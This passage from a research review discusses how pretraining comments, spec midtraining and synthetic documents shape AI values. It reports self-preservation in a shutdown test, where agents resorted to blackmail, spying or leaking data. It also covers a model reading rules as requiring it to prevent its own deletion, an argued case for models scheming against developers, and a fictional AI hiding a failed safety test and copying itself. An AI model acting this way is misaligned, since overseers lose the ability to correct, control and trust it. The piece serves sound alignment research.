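The first term is the same as it would be without a comment, so the model still learns to predict the harmful passage. It also learns how the assistant responds to such passages. The comment can act as a frame only in the last term, because that is the only one where it comes before the text being predicted.

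When the researchers moved the comments to the end of each document, which removes that last effect, the model followed the constitution clearly less well but did slightly better on moral dilemmas. Comments at the end are also written in response to more of the document. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from framing.

Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. One version's training data included comments throughout pretraining. Another's included them only in a final stage, when the researchers repeated the selected documents and computed the loss on the comments alone. Both versions therefore learned to predict exactly the same tokens, but the comments appeared at different points in training. All versions then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written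 in the voice of the comments.

Starting the comments early had a large effect on the models' values. In the larger models, comments from the start cut risky choices in dilemmas about AI by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining and by 19 compared with late comments. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used invented results and must decide whether to report it. The models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity.

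Starting the comments early mattered much less in the smaller models, where it beat starting late by about 4 points on the dilemmas. Model size and the amount of text grew together, so it's unclear which increased the advantage. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

The first-person voice seems to matter, since third-person comments and neutral summaries left the smaller models' constitution scores close to those of ordinary pretraining. Minder and colleagues also tested whether the assistant adopts principles that appeared only in the comments. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then used prompts that would normally bring it up. The model with early comments still cited the missing article 21% as often as usual, while the ordinarily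 pretrained model never cited it.

This is the most direct evidence that a voice from pretraining can become part of the assistant. But it concerns values, and the researchers didn't ask the models to describe themselves. The comments are also about harmful text in general, so expecting them to shape what a model learns from stories about AI is another extrapolation.

The main weakness is the link between the voice and the assistant, which Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. The advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the comments in style. When the token that introduces the assistant's answer was changed only during testing, the models lost much of their resistance to jailbreaks, although their values barely changed. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of every model, but those with early comments kept their lead. Mixing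 5% safety examples into the lessons repaired most of the damage. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the binding survives reinforcement learning. They measured values from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely.

### Explanations before examples

An explanation can also come in a separate stage of training, well before the examples it explains. Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program call their version *model spec midtraining*, after the "model spec", a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how a pretrained model first trains on generated memos, reports, blog posts and case studies that discuss the spec, and is then fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour.

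In one demonstration, the researchers first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents attributed these tastes to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements expressing these tastes. Afterwards, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

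The cheese examples fit both explanations, so they can't tell the model which value lies behind them. A simplified way to express this is

p(value | examples) ∝ p(examples | value) × p(value)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If both values predict the examples equally well, the first factor cancels and the earlier documents decide the result. A model that gave patriotism a weight of 0.9 before fine-tuning still gives it 0.9 afterwards, and now applies it to its own preferences.

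An inoculation prompt also supplies an explanation, but puts it in the training example itself. Fine-tuning then lowers −log p(y | x, s), where x is the request, y the answer and s the prompt. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on documents containing the explanation first, and fine-tuning then lowers the usual −log p(y | x), starting from the weights those documents changed. The framing text therefore comes earlier in training rather than earlier in the same document, and the behaviour can't become tied to a fixed prompt because the fine-tuning examples don't contain one.

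In the main safety test, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can resort to blackmail, spying or leaking data. Misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, an existing method, gave rates of 14% and 48% respectively. The researchers also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results.

The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both. Specs that gave reasons also worked better than lists of rules, which the models sometimes reinterpreted to excuse harm. For example, a model could treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that the rules required it to prevent.

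This evidence bears more directly on a model's self-concept than the special-token trial does. In their written reasoning, the trained models accepted that they would not last forever and recognised their own bias towards self-preservation. But the documents explained how the model itself should behave, so using earlier documents to prepare a model for stories about other AIs would be a new application.

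The best reason for doubt is that Jose and Stastny's documents failed to break the model's existing link between cheating and other bad behaviour. Li and colleagues had an easier task, because their explanations only had to support the behaviour in the examples. A developer who wants a model to read thousands of stories about treacherous AIs and conclude that they are not about it may also have to break an existing link.

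### What reasoning training leaves behind

Li and colleagues also did not test their method with reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers train their best models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, suggests this omission could matter a great deal. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

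On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On a wider set of conversation tests, the documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects, and the models that had read either kind were at least as well aligned as the model that had read neither. In one of these tests, the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. In simulated tasks where the models could cheat or act covertly, their average scores were indistinguishable.

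OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI safety may help mainly by making the subject prominent, however the AI in them behaves. If so, a frame that separates good AIs from bad ones would have less harm to prevent than Turner feared. But they tested only one set of fictional scenarios, about 340 million tokens long, and added it after pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, although that training was aimed at harmlessness and so encouraged similar behavior.

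### Whether invented documents could backfire

Nearly all of these methods depend on text that a language model wrote for the purpose. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Alexandre Variengien argues that a sufficiently capable model will notice that the articles and stories are invented, because nothing else in the training text refers to them and models are good at inferring where a text came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that models can learn to treat text differently according to its reliability. A model that understands its own situation might then conclude that its developers trained it on fabrications because they distrusted it. Variengien worries that it would adopt the role of the hero of *The Matrix*, who rebels against those who built the illusion he lived in, and scheme against its developers. Variengien calls this argument speculative.

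One reply is that no experiment has found such resentment, and that a model with no good examples in its pretraining might equally resent the later training that changes it. Another is that, to resent the documents, the model would have to understand its situation during pretraining or recall them in detail much later. By then the documents would already have had their effect, and they would be a small part of the invented text that developers use for many purposes. Variengien answers that exercises for building a skill differ from documents that make claims about the world.

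In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, which bear on part of the dispute, models absorbed most of the claims in synthetic documents even though they could recognise the documents as artificial. Variengien points out that claims contradicting basic knowledge were more brittle, and that more claims may be brittle in more capable models. The scale also differs, with Slocum and colleagues using about 20 million tokens per claim and Tice and colleagues generating about 11 billion in all. Neither side has evidence about whether a model that recognises such documents would turn against the people who made them.

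Both sides agree on telling the model during training what the documents are and why they are there, as a precaution. If warnings barely reduce what models learn, an honest label should also reduce it very little. Kutasov and colleagues' results support this, because their stories about good AIs reduced misbehaviour even though they were clearly fictional.

Developers can also word documents to avoid making false claims about a model. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents saying that Anthropic wants Claude to have a trait, that Claude tends to have it, and that Claude prefers to act that way. All three taught the constitution's facts better than the same material in conversations. The first wording stays true even if Claude turns out not to have the trait, so a developer doesn't have to invent evidence about how Claude behaves.

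### One story under four frames

Suppose the training text includes a story about Halden, an invented AI that runs a power station. Halden hides a failed safety test from its operators and copies itself to another computer. A developer could leave the story as it is, label it as fiction, add "The AI in this story is not you", or put a special token for other AIs before it. The four views of framing predict different effects on how often the finished assistant deceives people when the prompt contains no frame:

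| Frame | Labels help sort text | Models learn which labels to trust | Models absorb the passage regardless | An instruction can contain a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some increase, limited by the story's style | Depends on how well such stories have matched other text | Increase | Increase |
| Fiction label | Smaller increase | Smaller only if labelled fiction has been a poor guide to other text | Same increase | Little protection, since the label doesn't call for deception |
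| "Not you" | Smaller if all such stories have it | Smaller only if other text shows the assistant behaving differently | Same increase | Some protection if it makes deception more expected |
| Special token | Smallest increase | Smaller once the token has a track record | Same increase | Protection once the token has a meaning |

Existing results give little reason to rely on labeling a passage as fiction. If fictional AIs can influence a model for the better, fictional villains may influence it too.

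Another problem with the "not you" statement is that a model in pretraining is not yet a particular assistant, so it would have to connect "you" in an old document with the assistant it later becomes. The difference that Kutasov and colleagues found between answers about "Claude" and answers about "you" suggests that this connection is unreliable. Naming the assistant in the statement might help. The special token looks more promising if the training text also contains unmarked examples of good AIs. However, the quarantine token's leaks suggest that a prompt about rogue machines could still bring back Halden's behaviour.

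An experiment to decide between the views would need thousands of stories like Halden's, with names and events that appear nowhere else. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the stories with each frame, masking the frame, one copy on the stories without a frame, and one copy on no stories. Every copy would also be trained on the same unmarked documents about a well-behaved assistant and have the same post-training, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results suggest that the unframed stories might not make the assistant more deceptive than no stories would, in which case there would be nothing for a frame to prevent.

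The researchers would then remove the frame and separately measure what the model knows about Halden, whether it deceives people in realistic tasks, and what it says it would do itself. The proposal succeeds if knowledge stays the same while deception and self-description match those of the copy trained without the stories. If every frame leaves deception as high as in the unframed copy, the absorption view is right about this kind of text. Testing again with the frame, or with a prompt that resembles it, would show whether the behaviour had only become tied to the frame.

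Two more copies would distinguish between the remaining views. One would have a random token that no document explains. If this token protects the assistant as well as one with a taught meaning, a frame can work by sorting alone, without calling for the behaviour. The other copy would first be trained on text under two meaningless tokens, with only the text under the first matching the assistant's real behaviour. It would then be trained on stories that are similar across the two tokens. Only the view that models learn which labels to trust predicts that the assistant would take more from the stories under the first token.
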